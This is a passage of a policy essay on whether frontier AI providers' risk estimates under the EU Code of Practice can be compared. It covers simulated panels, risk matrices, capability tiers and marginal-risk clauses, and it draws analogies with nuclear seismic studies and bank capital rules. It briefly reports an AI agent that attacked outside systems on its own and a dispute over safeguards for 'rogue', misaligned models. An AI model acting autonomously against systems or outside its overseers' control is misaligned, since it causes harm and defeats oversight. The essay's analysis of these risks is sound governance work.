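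SaferAI's study came close to this situation, although SaferAI doesn't sell AI models. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate how much attackers would gain from the best current AI, and on one of its two benchmarks, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5's own abilities to define what the best current AI could do.

The obvious remedy is to use other companies' models. Lorenz and Fritz also tested GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download and run. Both predicted the benchmark scores about as accurately as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, although they came out after the benchmarks, so their training data may have included some of the answers. Even so, a provider or the AI Office could have an outside group run several such models on the same evidence. This wouldn't remove every shared bias, but no single company would control both the model under assessment and the estimates.

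A provider could run twenty simulated panels in an afternoon and publish only the most reassuring result, which it couldn't quietly do with human panels. To prevent such selective reporting, the provider would have to fix the language models, instructions and number of runs beforehand, and keep a record of every run. Jackson and colleagues, who note that policymakers may distrust even accurate simulated estimates, favour combining them with human oversight. In SaferAI's study, one specialist provided this oversight by reviewing all the simulated estimates for implausible values, which can catch an absurd figure but probably not one that is half what it should be.

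### Simulated members of the public

Researchers also use language models to simulate ordinary people's answers to surveys. They give the model a description of a person, with traits such as age, sex and education, and ask it to answer as that person would. These simulations are easier to check than simulated expert panels, because researchers can compare the answers with those of real people.

Language models have sometimes matched human survey answers well. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante and Verelst, 2025) compared answers from 189,696 synthetic profiles with a Chilean opinion survey. Accuracy exceeded 90 percent on questions about trust but varied considerably between questions, and the match was closest for people aged 45 to 59. A provider would therefore have less reason to rely on this method to learn what teenagers or pensioners fear.

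*Synthetic social data* (2025) compares the average answers of six language models with those of very small samples of World Values Survey respondents, on 15 questions in four countries. A single respondent was closer to the true national average than the synthetic data in 47.5 percent of cases, two respondents were closer in 60.8 percent, and 16 were closer in more than 86 percent. Even some small, unrepresentative groups did better than the language models. A provider that can't afford a national survey would therefore usually learn more by asking 16 people than by asking language models.

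Language models are worse at simulating minorities. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compared eight models with real respondents to 15 rounds of a Pew survey, covering every combination of identities that had at least 20 respondents. Among real people, each additional trait contributed to their opinions and groups became more distinctive as traits combined, whereas the simulated answers mostly reflected one trait. In 75 to 82 percent of groups defined by two traits, one trait alone explained the simulated answers better than both together. The models also tended to ignore race and religion, the strongest influences on real opinions.

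Chen (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four language models on American and international surveys and found that demographic traits predicted the simulated answers far better than they predict real people's. The models also produced divisions between groups that real people don't show. This seems to contradict the earlier finding, but both can be true if a language model exaggerates the trait it uses and neglects the rest. A simulated elderly Muslim woman might then give a caricature of an old person's answers, with little sign of her religion. A provider asking whether religious minorities fear AI that can identify them from their writing could get a confident and misleading answer.

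More detail about each person doesn't necessarily improve a simulation. *Necessary for What?* (2026) cites research in which simulated people based on hundreds of a real person's answers responded much like ones based on demographics alone. It adds that misreporting a group's views is itself a recognised harm to that group. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which presents a method for generating whole sets of survey answers, warns that these answers may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.

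Simulation can help a little with one purpose of consultation, finding overlooked harms. A language model can list consequences of a hospital shutdown that a security team forgot, drawing on published accounts of earlier shutdowns. But it can't supply unrecorded facts, such as that two dialysis clinics share a waterworks, and these are a large part of what affected people contribute. For value judgements, a simulated citizens' panel can at best predict how people would weigh a death against lost votes. Real participants can also change their minds after questioning an expert, and someone who disagrees with the result can ask them for their reasons.

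Using a language model to simulate stakeholders does not make a consultation fairer, because the people it simulates, such as the owner of a small firm, still have no say in the risks they bear. A provider can still use simulated respondents to find confusing questions before a real survey, but if it presents their answers in a Model Report as a consultation, the AI Office will wrongly think that people were asked.

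## Why different providers' risk estimates are hard to compare

The AI Office receives Model Reports from companies whose models have similar capabilities, so it has good reason to ask which model carries the greatest risk. Suppose two providers each believe their model creates a 2 percent chance per year of a ransomware attack that does €5 billion of damage. Their reports can still look very different, because each provider makes many choices in turning that belief into a published estimate.

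### From one belief to two reports

Providers assess different lists of scenarios. A provider that considers only criminals misusing its model will usually report less total risk than one that also considers an agent attacking outside systems on its own, as happened to Hugging Face. Someone comparing the totals might conclude that the second provider's model is more dangerous, when that provider has only considered more scenarios.

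Splitting a scenario can make its risk look smaller. The first provider might divide its 2 percent scenario by target, into hospitals, ports, banks and seven other sectors. If the ten attacks are equally likely and at most one can happen in a year, each has a 0.2 percent chance. A provider that calls anything below 1 percent "rare" will then report ten rare events where the other provider reports one event with a higher rating. The total expected loss is still €100 million a year, or €10 million for each of the ten events. Samwald and colleagues require signatories to judge whether each systemic risk as a whole is acceptable, and also the overall systemic risk, which should expose the problem. But the provider would need the probabilities to combine the ten events, because ratings of "rare" can't be added.

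Providers also use different baselines. For known biological and chemical threats, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023. In a hypothetical case, 4 percent of novices could complete a laboratory step with the tools of 2021, 6 percent with the models of 2023, 8 percent with competitors' current models and 9 percent with the new model. The new model's uplift would then be 5, 3 or 1 percentage points, depending on the baseline.

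Risk estimates also depend on what providers assume about safeguards. The Code requires the Model Report to compare the risk after safeguards with the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. If one provider publicizes only the first figure, say 0.4 percent, and another only the second, say 2 percent, equally dangerous models will appear to differ fivefold in risk.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, describes a related choice in testing. When OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks it refused. If a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, OpenAI's rule scores it at 70 percent. Counting refusals as failures gives 40 percent, and leaving them out gives 57 percent. OpenAI's rule tends to overstate capability,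 which is probably the safer error, but a competitor that counts refusals as failures could report 40 percent for an identical model.

Providers' estimates may also cover different periods and territories. A 2 percent yearly chance becomes 9.6 percent over five years, the period that the 272-expert Delphi panel considered. An attack that costs €5 billion worldwide might cost €1 billion in the EU, and a provider could defend reporting either figure, because the AI Act focuses on effects on the Union market but the damage from an attack can extend beyond it.

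Providers also count harm in different units. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the company's framework under the Code, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Ten thousand ransomware attacks on small firms, at €200,000 each, would cost €2 billion. A provider that added up a year's losses would count this harm, but one that treated each attack as a separate incident would not, because each loss is far below $1 billion.

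The choice of panel and pooling rule can change the figure as much as any of these, as it did for the three specialists who disagreed about ransomware. Readers can't allow for this unless the provider reports who answered and how it combined their answers.

Providers' estimates may be impossible to compare if they use different formats. OpenAI writes that it estimates systemic risks, "where appropriate and practicable", with tiers describing what a model might be able to do or help someone do. These tiers don't include probabilities, so readers can't tell whether a tier represents more or less risk than another company's probability estimate of 2 percent.

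Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks, but the Code requires them to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Outside researchers who compare companies therefore work mostly from documents that the companies have shortened themselves.

### Risk matrices

A common way to report risk is a matrix, a grid with rows for probability and columns for severity. Each cell has a label such as "moderate" or "high". The two providers could use these matrices:

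| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Row containing 2% | Unlikely (1–5%) | Possible (0.5–5%) |
| Column containing €5 billion | Major (€1–10 billion) | Extreme (over €2 billion) |
| Label of the cell | Moderate | High |

Both providers estimate the same expected loss, €100 million a year, and both have read their own matrix correctly. If the AI Office compared the labels, it would direct its questions to Provider B. If Provider A split the scenario into ten parts, each part would fall into the "rare" row of its matrix, where the label might well be "low".

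The same label can also cover very different risks. Provider A's "moderate" cell includes everything from a 1 percent chance of losing €1 billion to a 5 percent chance of losing €10 billion. The expected loss is €10 million in the first case and €500 million in the second, which is fifty times as much.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than a tenth. It can also rate the smaller risk higher. On Provider A's matrix, a 4.9 percent chance of losing €1.1 billion is "moderate", and a 0.9 percent chance of losing €9.9 billion is "low", assuming that is the label for a rare but major loss. Yet the expected loss is about €54 million in the first case and €89 million in the second.

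Cox found that risk matrices perform worst when probability and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe events are less likely. A matrix can then do worse than ranking risks at random. This is a serious limitation for AI risks, because an attack that kills a million people is presumably much less likely than one that closes a dental practice. Any sensible matrix will correctly rank two risks if one is both far more likely and far more severe than the other, but that ranking is obvious without a matrix.

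Giving all providers the same cut-offs would make Providers A and B agree on the label for the ransomware scenario, but it would not address the range of risks within each cell or the problem of splitting.

### What people mean by "unlikely"

When a provider describes a risk in words instead of using a matrix, people interpret those words very differently. In 1951, US intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had led the work, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers, which he recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

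Official definitions reduce the confusion only among people who use the same ones. US intelligence agencies define "very unlikely" as a probability of 5 to 20 percent, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines it as 0 to 10 percent. The IPCC could describe the 2 percent ransomware scenario as very unlikely, but a US analyst would have to call it "remote" or say there was "almost no chance". If an AI company calls a danger very unlikely without giving a range, readers have to guess which range it means.

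Readers also tend to ignore the official definitions of terms such as "very unlikely". The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the sentences conveyed. Even volunteers who had the definitions gave answers closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, so they overestimated the probability of events described as very unlikely. A regulator who misreads the risk of a catastrophe in this way may do little harm if the error applies equally to all companies. The error causes more trouble when one company writes "very unlikely" and another writes "2 percent", because readers would overestimate only the first.

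A specialist who has no idea whether a probability is 1 percent or 0.01 percent can write "between 0.01 and 1 percent". Words can express the same uncertainty honestly, and the specialist may prefer them if any number seems to claim too much, but a numerical range lets a reader see whether it overlaps with another provider's.

### Three providers' tiers for biological and chemical weapons

Capability tiers avoid some of these difficulties because they describe what a model can do. The table below lists three companies' tiers for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's come from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, Anthropic's from its 2026 policy and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its framework. The table omits OpenAI's Tier 1 because it covers models that give little advantage over a search engine, or only minor help to experts.

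| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | Tier 2 | CB-1 | Uplift Level 1 |
| Whom the model helps | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What it helps them do | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Make and use an existing type of weapon, with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
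| Higher tier | Tier 3: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention | CB-2: replaces the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon | None |
| Baseline | Tools of 2021 (Tier 2) | AI models of 2023 (suggested for CB-2) | No year in the tier's wording |

OpenAI's Tier 2 and Anthropic's CB-1 match fairly well. Both concern existing weapons and people with basic training, so a model that reached one would probably come close to the other. But the companies number their levels differently, so a reader who paired Tier 1 with CB-1 would be comparing a nearly harmless model with one that needs strong safeguards.

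The higher tiers are much harder to match. A model that could operate laboratory equipment and make a known, regulated pathogen without human help would reach OpenAI's Tier 3. It might still fall short of CB-2, since repeating a known procedure doesn't require the originality of a world-class weapons designer. A model might also reach Tier 3 by giving an expert enough help with a new pathogen, but fall short of CB-2 because it couldn't replace the other specialists on the team. If one company's model had reached its highest tier and another's had not, a regulator couldn't infer from this which model was more dangerous.

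Google DeepMind's level doesn't correspond directly to either of the other two companies' tiers. It defines actors by their resources, but someone with little money may have a doctorate in microbiology. The level also refers to expected harm, so to decide whether a model has reached it, Google DeepMind has to judge roughly how many people would try to cause harm and how much damage they would do. The other two companies' tiers can depend less on that judgement.

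Even OpenAI's own documents are hard to reconcile on cyber offence. The Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level and the Frontier Governance Framework's Tier 3 are worded almost identically. Both cover a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. But the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI explains that the documents serve different purposes, since the Frontier Governance Framework meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It is still odd that such different thresholds lead to the same tier, unless the tier hardly depends on the amount of harm.

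OpenAI still uses the older scale in public. Its *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 5 November, OpenAI gave the same rating to a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, whose predecessor was rated "High", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The company is also rewriting the document that defines these levels, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. Anyone who matches one company's tiers to another's will have to redo the work after each revision.

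Providers' risk tiers for harmful manipulation sometimes can't be compared because one provider has none. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among its capability thresholds. OpenAI's public summary has no tiers for it and describes the company's approach as exploratory, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release addresses these risks better than testing before release. OpenAI may be right about influence campaigns, whose effects depend on how far posts spread, but the Code requires tiers for four risks, including harmful manipulation.

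### How far do raters' own judgements drive their scores?

Several organisations have scored the companies' safety practices, but a regulator may still need to make its own comparison because these scores can rank the companies differently. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. In ratings that appeared the same month, SaferAI put Meta ahead, with 22 percent to Google DeepMind's 20 percent.

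The rankings differ partly because the reviewers assessed different things. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered a wide range of conduct, including current harms and the companies' plans for controlling very advanced AI. SaferAI focused more narrowly on how the companies manage risk. Both rankings could be right about what they cover, but a headline that calls either one a "safety score" would hide the difference in scope.

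*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks using a more detailed method, with 65 criteria derived from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

The 52 percent figure shows how demanding the scale is. Nearly half the points reward practices that no company had, and one of the most common gaps was the lack of a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust probabilities of catastrophe, would presumably not deduct points for that. The low scores thus depend partly on the raters' view that AI companies should manage risk as nuclear operators do. That view is reasonable, but it is one position in the dispute over capability tiers, and the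 scores aren't independent evidence for it.

Weights can change the companies' ranking as well as their scores. For example, one company's framework might earn 60 points for governance and 20 for risk estimation, while another's earns 30 and 45. With equal weights, the first leads by 40 to 37.5. If estimation counts double, the second leads by 40 to 33.3, even though nothing about either company has changed.

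Raters also have to interpret the documents. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) describes a dispute from February, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Outside experts said the company had failed to apply the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

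Both sides can cite the framework. Its list of safeguards for the High level includes protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, without conditions. The neighbouring description of the risk mentions misbehaving models "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A rater who follows the list would mark the company down for breaking its own rule, while one who reads the two passages together might not. Detailed criteria don't remove this kind of judgement, but they make it easier to find where two raters disagree.

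Ratings are most trustworthy when the answer is close to a documented fact, such as whether a framework names an outside evaluator or states a limit. They are weaker evidence that a company's estimates are accurate, because a company could score highly for a well-documented panel even if all its members were wrong.

### What online platforms' reports show

The nearest large test of comparable risk reports comes from social media, online shops and search engines. The EU's Digital Services Act requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content and effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. As under the Code, the companies must consider each risk's severity and probability. They must also pay for an independent audit and publish the assessment, though they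 may remove confidential information.

The Digital Services Act is more specific about consultation than the Code. A company's published reports must include information about any consultations it held to support its assessment. This requirement does not oblige the company to consult anyone, but readers can at least check the reports for this information.

In a March 2025 analysis, the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of organisations that CDT's European office coordinates, found little sign in the reports of meaningful consultation with civil society and affected communities. The coalition also argued that the companies concentrated on harmful material that users post and paid too little attention to the design of their own services, such as the systems that recommend videos. It said the companies provided too little data to show whether their safeguards worked. The coalition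 has an interest in more consultation, since its members would be among those consulted, but anyone can check the complaint about missing data by reading the reports.

Before the first reports were public, researchers expected them to be hard to compare. In *Cross-Cutting Issues for DSA Systemic Risk Management*, Broughton Micova, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the assessments exist mainly to show whether each company complies with the law, while systemic risks cut across services. False claims about a polling station, for example, may start on a video app, spread through a messaging group and appear in search results. Three providers reporting separately could each rate their own part as minor. The researchers wanted regulators to lead a joint analysis of all the assessments, with common definitions of the main concepts and harms and more consistent data collection.

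Some of the inconsistency between online services' reports is justified because the services differ greatly. An online shop has to consider dangerous toys and a video app has to consider what it recommends to teenagers, so identical reports from the two would be suspicious. Inconsistency is harder to justify among AI providers, because their models compete to do the same tasks and the Code gives all of them the same four risks to examine.

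The companies first had to present their assessments in August 2023, and Broughton Micova and colleagues expected the public versions more than a year later, in the autumn of 2024. Such a delay would be a bigger problem for AI. A shop or search engine changes little in a year, but an AI company may replace its main model several times, so outsiders would be comparing products that few people still use.

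### When one provider's limit depends on another's model

Providers' estimates can also affect each other. Some frameworks have marginal-risk clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released a similarly dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The reasoning is that if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, the company's restrictions prevent little harm and may drive legitimate customers to the less careful competitor.

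The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its protections stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy also allows arguments of this kind, but its board and trust must give approval when a Risk Report relies heavily on them.

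When each provider counts only the risk its model adds to that from existing models, every estimate can be correct and the total still too low. Suppose ransomware costs small firms €100 million a year. Either of two new models alone would raise the cost to €180 million, and both together would raise it to €195 million. If each provider takes the other's model as given, each reports a marginal risk of €15 million, which is the amount that withdrawing its own model would save. The two reports add up to €30 million, but the models together raise losses by €95 million, so €65 million appears in neither report.

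The order of release matters in the same way. A provider that releases first would report €80 million, and one that releases a month later would report €15 million, even if the models are identical. A reader who compared these figures would conclude that the second model was safer.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the competitor prevents it from copying the worst practice. Protection can still decline, because the least careful company sets the minimum, and a third company can then cite OpenAI's lower level as part of its own baseline.

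The AI Office discussed these clauses with the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026 and said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Two summaries from CADE, a civil-society project, describe the clauses slightly differently. The first describes companies that consider advancing their models' capabilities because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe systems. The second, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, refers to a change in a company's approach to safety, which is closer to OpenAI's clause.

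Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade article, dates the Office's own report of the meeting to 3 August and describes a stricter position, in which a company must meet strict requirements on evidence and procedure and document which competing model it is using as a reference. Neither of CADE's summaries mentions such documentation, so that requirement may be the magazine's inference. The article also reports that the Office has not settled on a method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe. Without a method, a company that wants to use the clause has to compare its own risk with a competitor's using reports that were not written to be compared.

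### Can differences between providers be useful?

There is a good case against making all providers estimate risk in the same way. If every provider used the same scenarios, experts and pooling rule, their figures would agree, but they would also share any mistake. A regulator might then take agreement among ten reports as strong evidence, even though all ten relied on the same panel.

Estimates can also differ because the companies do. One provider might put its ransomware risk at 1 percent because it sells only to businesses whose identity it has verified, while another puts its own at 4 percent because anyone can open an account. If a rule made both assume the same mix of users, both might report 2 percent. The AI Office could then compare the figures, but it couldn't tell from them that checking customers' identities reduces the risk. A scenario that appears in only one report may be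 one that the other companies overlooked, and a fixed list of scenarios would discourage anyone from adding it.

Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology is changing so fast, and she would let companies go on making different choices. She objects that these choices are hard to see. For example, OpenAI's decision to treat a refusal as a success looks like a technical detail in a system card, but OpenAI was deciding which error it would rather make. She wants companies to disclose such decisions in a public classification owned by the Office, so that the Office could see which companies tend to make the same choices and which are consistent outliers.

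Her argument seems right about methods that are still developing, as AI risk estimation is. It is less persuasive about conventions that contain no insight about the model. Nobody learns anything about ransomware when one company ends its "major" column at €10 billion and another begins its own at €2 billion, or when one counts damage over a year and another over five. The 1 percent and the 4 percent are informative only if both figures cover the same period and the same kind of harm, and both companies say who can use their models. The Office could then ask the second company why it doesn't verify its customers. Without those assumptions, the Office can't tell whether the gap comes from the customers or from a more pessimistic panel.

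## Whether shared questions, panels or procedures would make estimates comparable

The AI Office would have to make two providers use the same panel, or at least the same questions, to find out whether a gap between their estimates comes from their models or their panels. Its options range from asking every provider to fill in the same form, which changes little, to having one panel assess every model, which changes a great deal, with two remedies in between.

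### Four remedies

In two hypothetical reports on ransomware, Provider A estimates the chance of a €5 billion attack at 1 percent and Provider B estimates it at 15 percent. The table shows how the gap might shrink as the providers share more of their method. Each row adds to the rows above it.

| Remedy | What the providers now share | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | Nothing | 1% | 15% |
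| Reporting template | Period, territory, units and format | 1% | 3.2% |
| Questions and scenarios | The event, the attackers and the baseline | 1% | 2.4% |
| Procedure | Rules for choosing, questioning and pooling experts | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| One panel | The people who answer | 1.5% | 2% |

The template shows that Provider B's 15 percent covered five years, which is 3.2 percent a year if the chance is the same every year. Common scenarios then exclude attacks by AI agents acting on their own, which only Provider B had counted. The common procedure replaces Provider A's median with the arithmetic mean that Provider B uses. A single panel removes the difference that arose because Provider B happened to invite more pessimistic people. The remaining gap, between 1.5 and 2 percent, may come from differences in the models and in how the companies sell them.

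A template takes little work, and it would help even if it changed no estimate, because readers would learn who answered and how the provider pooled the answers. A template can't add a scenario that a provider never thought of, so common scenarios would cover more, but somebody has to write them and keep them up to date. A common procedure needs somebody to check that providers follow it. A single panel needs access to every company's unpublished tests, and it makes the provider's own estimate secondary.

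The AI Office could begin work on common scenarios without amending the Code. In the copy of the safety chapter hosted by the Future of Life Institute, Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take into account relevant information from the Office or its Scientific Panel when they list possible risks. A published set of scenarios would seem to qualify. Signatories would only have to consider the scenarios, and could decide that one didn't apply to their model.

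### The joint forecasts that signatories have discussed

The Code already allows for some joint estimation of dates. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory's framework must estimate when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range or a probability distribution, and it may draw on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". The signatory must justify the estimate and state its assumptions. Measure 3.4, which covers the probability and severity of harm, has no similar passage about other providers.

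The signatories discussed this at their taskforce's March 2026 meeting. They considered answering a shared set of questions twice a year, with the answers pooled and anonymised. The Forecasting Research Institute also gave them an introduction to forecasting. CADE describes the aim as an overall industry view that companies could update regularly and use in their risk assessments, and reports that further work would refine the methods.

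No public decision appears to have followed. CADE's account of the July meeting covers monitoring, marginal-risk clauses and copyright, and mentions an overview of current initiatives under the Code without listing them. Digital Magazin's longer account doesn't mention joint forecasts either. The Office may still be working on them, but nobody outside it can say which questions it would ask or who would collect the answers.

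Suppose six providers are asked how many months it will take them to build a model that can run a whole ransomware campaign unaided, and they answer 4, 8, 18, 20, 24 and 34. The published mean is 18 months and the median is 19. These figures are useful for planning. If next year's median is nine months, the industry expects faster progress than it did this year. The Office will eventually be able to check whether the industry was right. A provider whose own framework gives a date five years away would also have to explain the difference.

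The pooled figure doesn't show which company expects to have such a model in four months, though that is the company the Office most needs to talk to. It also doesn't show when the first one will appear anywhere, because that depends on the fastest company and the median describes a typical one. Averaging probabilities has the same weakness. If each of six companies gives itself a 20 percent chance of success within a year, the average is 20 percent, but the chance that at least one succeeds could be 74 percent, if their outcomes are independent, or 20 percent, if they all succeed or fail together.

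The question also has to name a specific capability. The companies' tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks don't match, so forecasts of when each company would reach its own next tier would refer to different things. Even a perfect forecast of the date would not show how much harm would follow. Joint forecasts would supply one input that every provider's risk model needs, but they would not close most of the gap between Providers A and B.

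Any shared exercise would also cover only the companies that take part. Meta hasn't signed the Code. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, have signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, promising to develop and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta haven't signed it, and it isn't yet clear how anyone will enforce it.

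### Two earthquake studies of the same nuclear plants

Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had estimated how often earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the power companies fund, had made its own estimates. Large earthquakes are rare in that region, so both studies relied on experts to say where earthquakes start, how often they occur and how quickly the shaking fades with distance.

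The two studies' mean estimates were far apart for many sites, with Livermore's usually higher, but their medians were much closer. Livermore had mostly questioned individuals, while the Electric Power Research Institute had used six teams of earth scientists, who worked from a common database and met in workshops. One of Livermore's five ground-motion specialists used a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models. It raised the mean but barely moved the median, as the specialist who said 40 percent did on the ransomware panel.

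The US Department of Energy, the Electric Power Research Institute and the regulator then paid a seven-member committee, known as SSHAC, to work out what had gone wrong. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) gives as its most important conclusion that differences in results came from procedure and not from technical matters. Most of its advice is therefore about how to run a study. The National Research Council, which reviewed the report, described its central theme as how to elicit and combine expert opinion.

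This conclusion came from a retrospective comparison of two studies that differed in many ways at once, so it is weaker than an experimental result. It gained some further support when Livermore questioned its experts again in the early 1990s, with more care over how they expressed uncertainty, and its estimates fell towards the other study's. Knowledge of ground motion had also advanced by then, so the change in procedure probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

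The committee's remedy was a set of four levels, which demand more work as the question becomes more important or more disputed:

1. A technical integrator (one person or a small team) reads the literature and weighs the competing models.
2. The integrator also contacts the people who proposed those models or hold relevant data.
3. The integrator brings these people together to argue in front of each other, then does the weighing.
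4. A facilitator convenes a panel whose members each weigh all the models, and combines their judgements.

At every level, the aim is to represent the spread of views that well-informed specialists would hold if they had all done the study. An expert who has spent a career defending one model must therefore either stop defending it when acting as an evaluator or take part only as its proponent. At the higher levels, peer reviewers watch the whole process because they could do little to correct a badly run workshop afterward.

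The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies*, from 2012, draw on 15 years of such projects. They describe three workshops, covering the data, the competing interpretations and feedback. For the feedback workshop, analysts make preliminary calculations and show the experts what their judgements imply. In PEGASOS, a Swiss project with four teams for earthquake sources and five experts on ground motion, the analysts also plotted how much each issue contributed to the total uncertainty. A provider could do the same for the ten factors in a ransomware model, since few of its experts would otherwise guess which of their answers contributed most to the uncertainty.

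For AI, the most useful idea in the guidelines is probably to combine one high-level study of a whole region with a simpler refinement for each site. Neighbouring plants share the same faults, so it makes no sense for each owner to convene its own experts on them. In 2012 the same three sponsors published a shared model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States, which replaced the corresponding parts of the two older studies. Similarly, AI providers' risk estimates depend on the same ransomware gangs. One joint study could estimate how many gangs there are, how often they attack and what a successful attack costs. Each provider would then estimate only how its own model changes those figures. This would remove disagreement about the shared figures without letting outsiders decide the estimate for any provider's model.

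The analogy with earthquakes fails in two ways. First, criminals change their methods when a safeguard blocks them, and victims improve their backups, while faults don't adapt. The second and more serious problem is time. The higher-level seismic studies take years, which makes sense for a plant that will run for decades, but a provider may release three models in that time. A joint study of gangs would need an update at least once a year, and providers would have to estimate uplift much faster than any panel of seismologists has worked.

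### Why bank regulators gave up on banks' own models

Banking regulators tried to make banks' own estimates of operational risk comparable, then abandoned the attempt. Operational risk is the risk of loss from outside events or from failures of processes, people or systems, such as fraud or a computer failure. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's 2004 rules, banks with their supervisor's permission could use internal models to calculate how much capital to hold against this risk. The capital had to cover a year's losses with 99.9 percent confidence, meaning that losses should exceed it in only one year in 1,000.

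No bank has a thousand years of records, so the rules required four inputs: the bank's own losses, losses at other banks, an assessment of its business environment and controls, and scenarios drawn up with experts. In a scenario workshop, managers might agree that a trading fraud costing €10 million or more happens once in ten years. The bank then had to extrapolate from that estimate to the loss it would expect once in 1,000 years.

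That step left banks a great deal of freedom. Suppose the chance of exceeding a loss falls tenfold whenever the loss grows tenfold. The one-in-1,000-year fraud then costs €1 billion. If the chance falls a hundredfold instead, the fraud costs €100 million. Two banks whose experts gave identical answers could therefore produce estimates that differed tenfold because their statisticians had chosen different curves. Banks also chose how to weigh scenarios against recorded losses and how far to assume that bad events would coincide. A lower result meant less capital, so each bank had a reason to prefer choices that reduced it.

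In a March 2016 consultation document, the Committee proposed withdrawing the internal models, citing their complexity and the lack of comparability caused by such varied modelling. The final rules of December 2017 replaced them with one formula. It takes 12 percent of a measure of the bank's income up to €1 billion, 15 percent of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18 percent of the part above that. A bank with €2 billion of such income therefore has a base figure of €270 million. The formula then adjusts this figure for average annual losses over ten years. If these are €18 million, the requirement stays at €270 million, and if they are €36 million, it rises to about €335 million.

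Anyone can check this calculation, and no expert takes part in it. But two banks with the same income and past losses get the same requirement, even if one has just dismissed its fraud department. The EU leaves out past losses too, so its requirement depends only on the size of the business. Regulators still expect banks to use scenarios to manage their own risks.

An equivalent formula for AI might combine a model's number of users with past incidents. It would not raise a new model's rating for a danger that has not yet caused harm, which is the kind the Code is most concerned with. Bank capital also serves a different purpose, since it pays for losses after they occur, and no reserve held by an AI provider could undo an epidemic. But the incentives are much the same, because a low estimate also saves a provider money, either by reducing spending on safeguards or by allowing an earlier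 release. The Basel rules specified what went into the models but left the arithmetic open, and a common template for AI that did the same could have a similar result.

### Who could run a shared exercise

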